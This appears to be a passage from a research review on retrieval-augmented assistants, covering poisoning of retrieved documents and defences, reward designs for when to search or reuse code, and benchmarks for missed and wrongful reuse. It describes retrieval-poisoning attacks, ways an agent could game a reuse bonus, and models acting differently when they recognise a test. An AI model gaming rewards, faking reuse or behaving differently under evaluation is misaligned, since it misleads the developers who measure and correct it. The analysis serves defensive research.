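In May 2024 Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results, suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. The suggestion apparently came from an old Reddit joke, which the system treated as advice even though nobody had planted it to fool a model.

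Deliberate planting is better documented in political news, though its effect is disputed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites in 33% of its tests. Some of its prompts assumed that the claims were true. A later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found that chatbots repeated disinformation in only 5% of answers. It suggested that the network's pages mostly turned up on topics that reliable sites hadn't covered, where there was little else to retrieve.

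### Defences against poisoning

One simple defence is to retrieve more passages, so that a few planted texts can't fill the list. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 passages instead of five, the attack still worked about 40% of the time on one set of questions. The model also had to read ten times as much text, and the extra passages can distract it.

In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, telling GPT-5.5 to use its own knowledge and warning it about errors made it far less likely to follow a false sentence. But the same instruction could make a model ignore a correct update, which is what retrieval should provide.

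Attackers can evade filters that look for suspicious wording by changing the wording. *RAGSentinel* instead checks for agreement among the retrieved documents. A simple version would answer the question separately from each of ten passages and return the most common answer. Two genuine passages that agree would outvote one planted passage, but five planted passages could outvote four genuine ones. This version would also need about ten model calls per question instead of one.

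This kind of vote works only if the passages are independent, and removing exact duplicates won't catch copies that someone has reworded.

Voting can also suppress a correct update. If a regulator halves the maximum dose of a drug and the search returns one page with the new figure and nine with the old, the vote favours the old, dangerous dose. A system can't distinguish a regulator's new page from an attacker's planted one by counting alone, so it has to consider who published each page.

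A publisher can attach a digital signature that lets a program confirm where a document came from and that nobody has altered it, so an attacker can't pass off a fake page as the NHS's. Zhang, Jiang and Lu found that models tend to follow a record marked as trusted, so a reliable label should help the model as well as the search.

A signature doesn't help if the attacker controls the publisher's systems. In the second attack on LiteLLM, the company's own release process signed the malicious version. A guideline also keeps its valid signature after a newer version replaces it. And few papers and guidelines have signatures that an assistant can check, so a system that required them would have little to search.

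The most direct defence is to restrict who can add documents. The survey describes systems that control where a collection's texts come from, filter the passages a search returns, or limit which documents each user can retrieve. Limiting retrieval mainly protects confidential documents and does little against false ones. An outsider trying to poison a closed collection of hospital guidelines would have to deceive its editors or break into the system. A collection that anyone can edit, or that automatically copies pages from the web, is much easier to poison.

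### Closed collections and the open web

A small closed collection is harder to poison than the open web, but it is more likely to lack an answer or to contain an outdated one. Someone has to notice each new guideline, review it and remove the edition it replaces. If that takes three months, the assistant gives outdated advice in the meantime. The open web may have the new edition within hours, alongside old copies and whatever an attacker has posted.

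For software, an assistant can often avoid this choice by reading the documentation on the maintainers' site for the version the project has installed. This source is narrow and usually up to date, though an attacker who gains control of the site could still poison it.

For drug doses, a closed collection is the safer default. The assistant can search official sites for newer editions, but it should report what it finds to the collection's maintainer instead of changing the dose on its own. If the new page comes from the publisher and appears to lower a limit, the assistant should also tell the user the limit may have been lowered and advise them to ask a pharmacist before taking more. An attacker who faked such a page could cause a false alarm but could not make the assistant recommend a higher dose.

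## Teaching a model when to retrieve

An assistant that looks everything up wastes time on questions it could have answered from memory, and each search may bring in an outdated or planted text. One that looks up too little repeats whatever it learned in training. Developers can change when an assistant searches through a rule that doesn't alter the model, through training, or through written guidance.

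### Comparing two answers from memory

Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *PAIRS*, describe a rule that needs no training:

1. The model answers the question from memory.
2. It writes a pseudo-source, a passage like one a search might return, and answers again with that passage in view.
3. If the two answers agree, the system returns the answer without searching.
4. If they differ, the system searches once with the question and once with the pseudo-source. It keeps the three documents that best match both, and the model answers from those.

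PAIRS ran a search for 75.5% of the questions in six factual question sets. With Qwen2.5-7B, it gave exactly the expected answer 35.0% of the time, compared with 33.7% for ordinary RAG and 21.2% without retrieval. The improvement came from its two-way search, since running that search on every question scored 35.6%. Skipping a quarter of the searches lowered the score by about half a point. To save those searches, the model had to write a passage and a second answer for every question, which is worthwhile only if searching is slow or expensive.

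Skipping a search can also prevent a mistake. In one example, the question required comparing two people's birth dates, which the model could produce correctly without searching. Ordinary RAG retrieved only one of the dates and produced a wrong answer.

PAIRS can miss errors because both answers come from the same weights. A model that learned the old location of a LangChain function will probably put it in the pseudo-source too, and the two answers will agree. Chen and colleagues tried searching whenever an answer from memory contained a number, since models often get numbers wrong. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 points, but the test questions were mostly trivia. For drug doses, where nearly every answer contains a number, this rule would make the assistant search almost every time, which is a sensible default.

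### Learning from marked examples

In supervised training, a model learns to imitate example responses. Self-RAG, from 2023, is the best-known early use of this for retrieval. Its examples contain what *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls reflection tokens, special markers for whether to retrieve and whether a passage supports the answer. The trained model therefore writes these markers itself, and the program around it searches when the model writes a marker for retrieval.

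Where a marker belongs depends on the model, because one model may need to look up an answer that another can easily give from memory. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore based its training examples on the model's own results. The model answered each training question several times from memory. If at least half the answers were right, the example taught the model to rely on memory. Otherwise, it taught the model to search.

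They compared supervised training with reinforcement learning for teaching a model when to search. Supervised training produced slightly more correct answers with Qwen2.5-3B (37.0% vs. 36.0%) but fewer with Llama-3.2-3B (36.6% vs. 39.0%). Both models made worse decisions about when to search after supervised training, perhaps because its examples contained only the decision, while the reinforcement learning version reasoned first.

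### How a reward teaches searching

In reinforcement learning, nobody has to mark when to search. The model attempts each question several times with a search engine available, and a program scores the final answers, typically 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A common method called GRPO then compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}$$

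Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. These choices include whether to search and how to word the queries.

Search-R1, a standard method from 2025, rewards right answers in this way. When Lin and colleagues tested a released 7-billion-parameter version, it searched for every question, although it could have answered 27.6% of them from memory. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed a model through training with this kind of reward. By step 50 it hardly ever answered without searching, and by the end of training about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence.

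Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus $k$ if it searches. If it is right with probability $p$ from memory and $q$ after a search, its average reward is $p$ without searching and $q-k$ with searching. Training therefore favors searching only when $q-p$ exceeds $k$.

| Right from memory ($p$) | Right after a search ($q$) | Charge ($k$) | Reward from memory | Reward from searching | What the model learns |
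|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.90 | Search |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | Search |
| 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.80 | Answer from memory |

When there is no penalty for searching, as in the first row, even a tiny improvement justifies a search. In the last row, the penalty stops the search. The user loses a source they could have checked, but the model's reward doesn't reflect that loss.

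The reward also treats all mistakes alike. If a wrong answer costs $L$ and the source itself is worth $v$ to the user, searching is better when

$$L(q-p)+v>k$$

In the last row, with $v=0$, searching is the better choice when $L$ is above 5. A developer could therefore keep the charge for searching and still teach the model to look up doses, for instance by penalizing a wrong dose ten times as heavily as a wrong film director. With $L=1$, searching would be the better choice only if the source were worth more than 0.08.

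Another problem is that $p$ can change after training. A model might recall a function's name correctly 95% of the time during training, then be wrong every time after the maintainers remove the function. It would still tend to answer from memory.

### AdaSearch and selective penalties

A fixed penalty for each search is hard to get right. Tang and colleagues found that such a penalty made training collapse at around step 250, as the model stopped searching even when it needed to. The calculation assumes that the model can estimate $p$ and $q$ for each question, but a model can also increase its reward by learning a general habit of not searching.

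AdaSearch avoids the search penalty by training the model to answer questions first and to decide whether to search in a later stage. In the first stage, the model gets each training question under two prompts, one requiring an answer from memory and the other allowing up to three Wikipedia searches. The reward is 1 for an exact match with the expected answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO compares memory attempts only with other memory attempts, and search attempts only with other search attempts, so improving one skill doesn't weaken the other.

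The second stage trains the model to decide whether to search. The program labels each question by whether the model answers it correctly from memory at least half the time. Given a third prompt, the model reasons about whether its own knowledge is enough, then answers yes or no. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the label. In use, the model makes this decision first, then receives the memory prompt if it answered yes or the search prompt if it answered no.

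The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's average results across seven question sets. IKEA is an earlier method that combines a penalty for searching with a bonus for searching when the answer turns out to be wrong.

| Training method | Right answers | Of the questions it didn't search for, share it knew | Of the questions it knew, share it didn't search for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1% | Almost always searched | 0.0% |
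| Charge of 0.05 per search | 33.2% | 36.1% | 76.8% |
| IKEA | 35.3% | 45.0% | 53.4% |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 45.1% | 68.8% |

AdaSearch made 34–38% fewer searches than Search-R1 and lost about two points of accuracy, a better tradeoff than the fixed penalty for searching produced. But when it decided not to search, it was wrong more than half the time. The scoring overstates this error rate because it required an exact match, while the training labels accepted any answer that contained the right words. Even so, a model like this is not ready to decide when to skip retrieving a clinical guideline.

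The labels partly explain the result, because they depend on $p$ but not $q$. A question that the model gets right 60% of the time from memory and 95% of the time after a search is still labeled for answering from memory. Learning to defer, by contrast, compares the model with the expert. When Lin and colleagues raised the threshold above one half, the model searched more and got more answers right. A separate decision step also makes it easy to overrule the model. For example, a hospital could skip that step for dose questions and always use the search prompt.

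SAAS still penalizes searches, but selectively. During training, the model attempts each question with and without search. If it can answer without searching, SAAS penalizes every search. If it succeeds only with search, the penalty applies only to searches beyond the smallest number that produced a right answer. If the result is unclear, SAAS penalizes no searches. The penalty never applies to wrong answers, and it starts only after accuracy has stopped improving.

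With Qwen2.5-3B, SAAS reached 45.8% accuracy with 1.13 searches per question, compared with 41.2% and 1.47 for Search-R1. Applying the penalty from the start of training lowered SAAS's accuracy to 40.9%. Accuracy fell to 42.8% when the list of questions needing a search was made before training and never updated. The list became outdated because the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

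With the larger Qwen2.5-7B, a method called HiPRAG was slightly more accurate than SAAS (49.8% compared with 48.7%) but made more than twice as many searches. SAAS is probably the better choice for trivia, but if the user wants a source, many of the searches it skips may have been worth making.

### Rewarding an answer that depends on its source

A model can search, ignore the results and answer from memory, and a reward for correctness doesn't distinguish this from an answer based on the evidence. Search-G1 tries to reward answers that depend on the evidence. Cheng and colleagues test for this by deleting the retrieved text, keeping the model's reasoning, and having it answer again. If the answer changes, it probably depended on the retrieved text.

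Doing this for every attempt would be slow, so they train two small predictors on the model's internal activity. One estimates $d$, the chance that deleting the evidence would change the answer. The other estimates $b$, the chance that the model could have answered from memory. A right answer then earns

$$1+\lambda\,d\,(1-b)-\eta\,c\quad\text{with a search, or}\quad 1+\alpha\,b\quad\text{without one}$$

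where $c$ is 1 if the model searched more than once and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$, $\eta$ and $\alpha$ set the size of each term. If $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ are equal and the answer depends entirely on one search, searching earns more only when $b$ is below one half.

On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-7B trained with Search-G1 answered 51.2% correctly with 1.86 searches per question, compared with 41.7% and 3.09 searches for Search-R1. When Cheng and colleagues changed the key fact in the retrieved text, the model kept its old answer 2.8% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Search-R1.

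Paying GPT-5 to judge whether the evidence supported each answer worked about as well on one important measure, the share of answers that human reviewers found both right and supported. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, that share was 36.0% for the Search-G1 model and 35.5% for the model trained with GPT-5 as judge. The predictors save the cost of the judge, but they need regular retraining. Without it, the evidence-use predictor was only slightly better than chance by step 150.

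The formula rewards the wrong behavior for vetted artifacts. The bonus for relying on evidence shrinks as $b$ rises, so a model that can recall the paracetamol dose gets a higher reward for reciting it than for consulting the NHS page. A developer who wants sourced doses could remove the factor $(1-b)$ and the bonus for answering from memory on dosing questions. Cheng and colleagues found that removing such terms reduced accuracy and increased searching on general questions, so the change should apply only where a source matters.

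### Why passing tests doesn't teach reuse

Rewards for programming usually depend on running the code. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends this whenever tests are available. The reward in *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) requires an agent to fix a bug without breaking anything that worked before, which discourages tricks such as weakening the tests. It also gives partial credit for passing some of the tests.

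None of this gives an agent a reason to call an existing function. Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times, calling the project's `slugify` function in four attempts and writing a new one in the other four. If all eight pass, each earns a reward of 1, the average is 1, every $A_i$ is zero, and training changes nothing. If calls fail slightly more often because the interface is unfamiliar, the reward favours rewriting. A penalty on token use could do the same, since Orlanski and colleagues' agents used more tokens when they had a library.

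A Lean prover has the same incentive. If the reward is for any proof that Lean accepts, the prover gets full reward whether it cites `Nat.exists_infinite_primes` or proves the theorem again.

No one seems to have published results from training a coding agent with a reward for reusing vetted code. The closest work is *CodeScout* (2026), which rewards an agent for identifying the right files, modules and functions. That should help agents that can't find existing code, but the agents in RepoReuse rewrote functions they had already read. It is less clear whether anyone has trained a prover to reuse lemmas.

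A reward for reuse could start from Ma and colleagues' measures of reuse and duplication. Suppose a passing attempt earns 1, plus a bonus of 0.10 if it calls the existing function. Attempts that write new code and pass 90% of the time would earn 0.90 on average, while attempts that call the function would earn slightly more even if they passed only 82% of the time ($0.82\times1.10=0.902$). That bonus is too large if the aim is working software. With a bonus of 0.01, attempts that call the function would have to pass about 89.1% of the time to earn as much as those that write new code.

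The smaller bonus can still teach reuse, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight attempts pass and four earn the bonus, those four each have an $A_i$ of about 0.94, whether the bonus is 0.10 or 0.01. But an attempt that earned the bonus by faking reuse would get the same $A_i$, so the program that awards the bonus has to be good at rejecting fake reuse.

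| How an agent could earn the bonus without useful reuse | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|
| Import a library and never call it | Count calls made while the tests run, not import lines |
| Call a function and ignore its result | Make the function return a wrong value and check that a test now fails |
| Call a function that doesn't fit | Pay the bonus only if the program also passes tests the agent hasn't seen |
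| Install a new package just to use it | Count only code already in the project or on an approved list |

A penalty for duplication would need similar care. Ma and colleagues' measure detects a rewritten function by the other functions it calls, so an agent could avoid detection by copying those too. The measure also doesn't cover many small helpers, because they call too few functions.

The reward should also leave the agent free to write new code when no existing code fits. A bonus based on one reference solution could push the agent towards that solution even when ten simple lines of new code would be better.

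### What developers' written guidance asks for

Developers can also state the behaviour they want in words. OpenAI (2025) does this in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version asks for "evidence-based information from reliable sources" on factual questions, and for citations "when appropriate" if the assistant presents competing views. In one sample answer, about exam scores, the assistant searches the web and cites the organisation that runs the exam. But "when appropriate" leaves the model to decide when a source is worth the effort.

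The same version tells the assistant to ask permission or avoid a tool if it is unsure whether the tool is trustworthy. That advice is about sharing private data, but it would also suit a coding agent about to install an unfamiliar package. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in details the user left open while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. Which library to use is often such a detail, and installing one has side effects.

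OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the 18 August 2026 version clarifies what to do when a user's question rests on a false or unsupported premise, and adds a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train Claude, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, but accept that rules make sense when errors are serious enough to make predictability essential. By that standard, a fixed rule to retrieve suits drug doses and password storage, while an agent can use its judgment about whether to retrieve a string helper function. The constitution also mentions more specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and tool integrations.

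The constitution warns that training a model on a narrow rule can have broader effects. Its example is a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this isn't in the person's interest, that comes to care more about protecting itself than about the person. A rule to cite a source for everything might similarly teach a model to add links for show.

A team can give a coding agent more specific instructions, such as "Search the project and its installed packages before writing a helper. Ask before adding a dependency." The earlier prompt experiments suggest that such instructions can increase reuse, though the agent may skip some steps. Lulla and Zhang's planned experiment should provide better evidence on the choice between a library and custom code.

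*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested how well OpenAI's models follow general guidance, using 596 prompts covering 225 parts of the Model Spec. The share of responses that complied ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the responses, so it may have favoured answers like its own, although people reviewed the prompts and checked the grading instructions against sample answers.

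The test doesn't isolate the effect of the written guidance, because the newer models differ in many other ways. The test has fewer than three prompts for each part of the document, so it can't measure precisely how well models follow the advice on sources. It also covers only text conversations. OpenAI tests its agents separately and internally, so these scores don't show whether a coding agent checks for an existing function or asks before installing a package.

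## Measuring whether a model retrieves when it should

Developers who train an agent to reuse vetted artifacts cannot tell whether the training worked from accuracy or reuse rate alone. Accuracy does not detect under-deference, since the agents that Ma and colleagues tested could duplicate code and still pass. If every case has a suitable function, as in RepoReuse, reuse rate does not detect over-deference either, because an agent that calls whatever it finds gets a perfect score.

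### A two-sided test

A two-sided test includes cases where a fitting artifact exists and matched cases where none does. The tester makes a matched case by keeping the request the same and changing what the agent can find. For the paracetamol question, the collection could hold the current NHS page, nothing about paracetamol, a page with the wrong limit, a superseded leaflet, or a leaflet for children.

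The test produces two rates:

- Missed reuse is the share of cases with a fitting artifact in which the agent doesn't use it.
- Wrongful reuse is the share of the other cases in which the agent uses an unsuitable artifact anyway.

Researchers who study how people rely on AI advice face the same problem. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some measure the two errors separately, while others combine them into a sum or a ratio.

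Suppose a test has 200 cases, and a suitable artifact exists for 120 of them. Agent A uses the suitable artifact in 90 of those 120 cases and uses an unsuitable one in 20 of the other 80. Agent B always uses any artifact it finds, and agent C always writes its own.

| Agent | Missed reuse | Wrongful reuse | Total if both errors cost 1 | Total if wrongful reuse costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 120 (25%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 50 | 130 |
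| B | 0 of 120 (0%) | 80 of 80 (100%) | 80 | 400 |
| C | 120 of 120 (100%) | 0 of 80 (0%) | 120 | 120 |

A benchmark built only from the 120 fitting cases would rank B first. On all 200 cases, A is best if both errors count equally, and C is slightly better than A if wrongful reuse counts five times as much as missed reuse. If wrongful reuse counts $w$ times as much, the weighted error totals are $30+20w$ for A, $80w$ for B and 120 for C. B is best when $w$ is below 0.5, A when $w$ is between 0.5 and 4.5, and C when $w$ is above 4.5.

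The ranking also depends on how often a fitting artifact exists. If 180 of the 200 cases had one and the agents' rates stayed the same, the totals with $w=5$ would be 70 for A, 100 for B and 180 for C, so C would drop from first place to last. A benchmark should therefore publish both rates and let each team apply its own costs and mix of cases. It should also report accuracy, because these totals omit any mistakes in what C writes, which the cost formula would include.

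### Grounding and tool calls

Grounding tests check whether a model's answer keeps to a supplied document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scores grounding, memory, search and questions about images separately, then averages the four. Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on search (83.8% to 63.9%) and memory (76.4% to 63.2%) but did worse on grounding (69.0% to 74.2%). Its average was nearly seven points higher, which hides the lower grounding score. The grounding test also instructs the model to use only the document, so it doesn't measure whether the model can judge when to use one.

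*RefusalBench* (2025) includes unsuitable documents. It alters the source text for questions that leading models had answered correctly, then measures how often models refuse when they should answer and answer when they should refuse. But it gives no credit for answering from memory, even when the model's answer is more accurate than the document.

The existing benchmark closest to a two-sided test is about tool use. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 tasks that needed a tool, such as a database lookup, and 250 that didn't.

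| Model | Skipped a needed tool | Called a tool needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.2% | 77.7% |

Most of the models skipped needed tools far more often than they made needless calls. Llama-3.1-70B did badly on both, so a model that calls tools often may still fail to call them when it should. However, the tools in this test are always right, even though they return values that contradict what a model probably learned in training. The test therefore doesn't penalize a model for accepting every result.

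*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tests the opposite case by corrupting the tools' results. Even when a tool returned an unrelated answer or a number that was far off, agents adopted it in an average of 12.6% to 27.3% of runs, depending on the tool.

Whether a task needs a tool also depends on the model. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, had each model answer every question without searching, then with a required search, and then with the choice of whether to search. On 500 requests to describe something mentioned in real chat logs, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without searching, 0.86 when it always searched, and 0.85 when it chose for itself. Taking the better of the first two answers to each question would have scored 0.94. Searching therefore helped with some questions and hurt with others, but the model did no better by choosing than by never searching.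 Part of the gain from taking the better answer is probably luck, since the better of two varying answers tends to score higher even if searching makes no difference.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also defines the need for a tool separately for each model. Depending on the model, the decision whether to call a tool was wrong for 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions.

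### Missing answers and outdated sources

Abstention tests cover cases where no available source has the answer. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) contains 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the video game Minecraft. The unanswerable ones are about features that the game's wiki documented only after the researchers saved their copy. One is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the saved pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour isn't a recognised item and so provides 0 points. The researchers count this as an error because a feature missing from old pages may still exist.

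In 38 of 40 combinations of model and thinking setting, a single search made models more likely to admit they didn't know. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the opposite. Across nine models, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, without which the average drop is about 2.5 points.

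The kind of question may explain the rest of the disagreement. A list of every other kind of horse armour makes it obvious that copper is missing, but a search for "What is the capital of Georgia?" can return a confident answer about either the country or the American state. Both studies found that more searching reduced abstention. When Thakur and colleagues let models request up to two more rounds of search, correct abstention fell in 30 of the 40 combinations, and accuracy on answerable questions barely changed (68.5% to 69.3%).

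*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) has the best design for testing outdated sources. It uses 317 answers that were later reversed in medicine, law, software and platform policy, each with a document for the old answer and one for the new. Four open models followed the current document in 97–100% of trials. In a stress test, one outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right without it.

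Outdated documents overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers, and a prompt telling the model to follow the documents raised that share to 66%.

For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document the same and changed only the date of the question, so that the old advice was valid in one version and superseded in the other. Models responded only slightly to the date alone. When the prompt also stated when the advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. A system that stores an end date for each guideline could add that statement automatically.

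Tests of whether models can write code for a particular library version mostly measure memory. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models without tools on completing code for particular versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Naming the version in the prompt made no measurable difference, while supplying the documentation raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. These results show how much a model could gain from looking up a function, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model would choose to look it up.

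Two newer projects give the agent that choice. *YUL* (2026) has 60 tasks that ask for a feature without naming a package, and checks whether the agent picks an out-of-date version. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring agents on whether they reuse a project's existing packages, avoid unnecessary new ones and choose safe versions.

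### Artifacts that nearly fit

The best evidence on near fits comes from agent skills, which are written procedures, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load for a task. *SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an agent picks the right skills from a library and picks none when none applies. Its selection score runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the agent misses a needed skill or adds an unsuitable one. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 when the library also contained 50 unrelated skills, and 0.59 when the 50 extra skills were similar to the right ones but didn't apply. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 0.87 to 0.71. Most models were good at picking none when none applied, so choosing between similar skills was harder.

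For their benchmark, Zhu and colleagues kept only tasks that agents usually fail without the right skill, so it can't show whether an agent knows when its own solution would be good enough. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the test tasks with no skills and 80% with the right ones.

| Benchmark | Artifact fits | Absent or not needed | Wrong or outdated | Nearly fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoReuse (Ma and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | No |
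| FACTS grounding test (Cheng and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | No |
| ToolFailBench (Soni) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| DeclineCraft (Thakur and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stale-document test (Ahmed and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| SkillCoach (Zhu and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

### Deciding what counts as a correct choice

Measuring retrieval requires deciding which artifacts fit each request, and a convenient shortcut can mislabel many that do. Many benchmarks list the documents that answer each question and count any search that misses them as a failure. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, had a model read the results of these "failed" searches. It found the answer in an unlisted document in 28% of them with the weakest search engine and 72% with the strongest. A two-sided test that used this shortcut would count many correct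 uses of a source as wrongful reuse, and the error would grow as search improved.

Experts can also misjudge which artifacts will help. *SkillsBench* (2026) describes tasks where agents did worse with a skill that people had selected for them. On one exam-scheduling task, success fell by 7.4 points, as part of a pattern in which a generic recipe displaces the agent's own better strategy. A tester could have two experts independently judge whether an artifact fits the task, check their judgments by having an agent use it, and leave out cases where the results disagree.

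Often more than one artifact is acceptable. One task in *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) needs a mathematical function that PyTorch and SciPy both provide, and a test that accepted only one library's version would penalise a good answer. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) reports a strict score, which counts only current functions, and a lenient one, which also counts deprecated functions that still work. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that skills other than the designated right one can still help an agent. An evaluation should therefore supplement its list of right answers with hidden tests that decide whether an unlisted choice works.

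It can also be hard to tell whether the agent used an artifact. A model that writes `PasswordHasher().hash(password)` without opening a file has still reused the library, and some of the agents that Orlanski and colleagues tested imported libraries they had never opened. A model can also reproduce a library function's source code from memory, which looks like new code because there is no record of the copying. The tester can check which functions run if the output is code, or change the source and see whether the answer changes if it is text, as in the citation tests. Using artifacts written specially for the test prevents models from recalling them from training.

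A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, for example by searching more carefully than usual or treating every odd document as a trap. Invented tools and unusually tidy tasks make a test easier to recognise. Even a small clue can distort the results. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) found that removing a textual marker from outdated facts in an earlier benchmark lowered baseline accuracy by up to 14 points. A developer can have reviewers judge the same kinds of choice in a sample of real sessions, then compare their findings with the test results. If missed reuse is 10% in the test and 40% in real sessions, the test is too easy or the model is behaving differently during it.

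### An experiment with five versions of each task

None of the benchmarks in the table covers every kind of case, and few let the agent choose between using a real artifact and writing a competent version itself. An experiment could fill that gap with 100 programming tasks, each in five versions. One task might ask for a report on how many working days each order took to ship. The project's policy file lists the current public holidays, and the request says not to count the day of the order.

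| Version | The project's `working_days` function | A good choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fits | Follows the policy and the request | Call it |
| Absent | Doesn't exist | Write one |
| Wrong | Miscounts in leap years | Repair it or write a new one |
| Outdated | Lacks a holiday added this year | Update it or write a new one |
| Nearly fits | Counts the day of the order | Call it and correct the result, or write a new one |

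The request would be identical in all five versions, and no label would mark a function as old or faulty. Hidden tests would fail if the agent left the mismatch in place. Calling the nearly fitting function and subtracting the extra day is a good choice, so only uncorrected use would count as wrongful reuse. In the absent version, wrongful reuse would mean installing an unsuitable package.

The tester should keep only tasks that the agents usually complete in the absent version, so that writing new code is a realistic option. The tester should also record whether the agent opened the existing function, to separate poor search from poor judgment. With 100 fitting cases, a missed-reuse rate of 25% would have a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points, which is small enough to tell agent A from agent B but too large to rank two similar agents. The tester should report a separate rate for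 each of the four kinds of wrongful reuse, since an agent might notice a missing holiday but overlook the extra day.

The developer could tell the agent in half of the runs that the report is for an informal chart, and in the other half that it determines customers' refunds. A good agent should check the function more carefully when refunds depend on it, so its rate of wrongful reuse should fall, though its rate of missed reuse may rise somewhat. If neither rate changes, the agent isn't taking the stakes into account, and the developer has to set stricter rules for high-stakes tasks.

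The same design would work for drug doses, with guideline pages in place of functions. But in the version where the guideline page is missing, the model should decline and refer the person to a pharmacist, because no hidden test can check a dose that the model made up.
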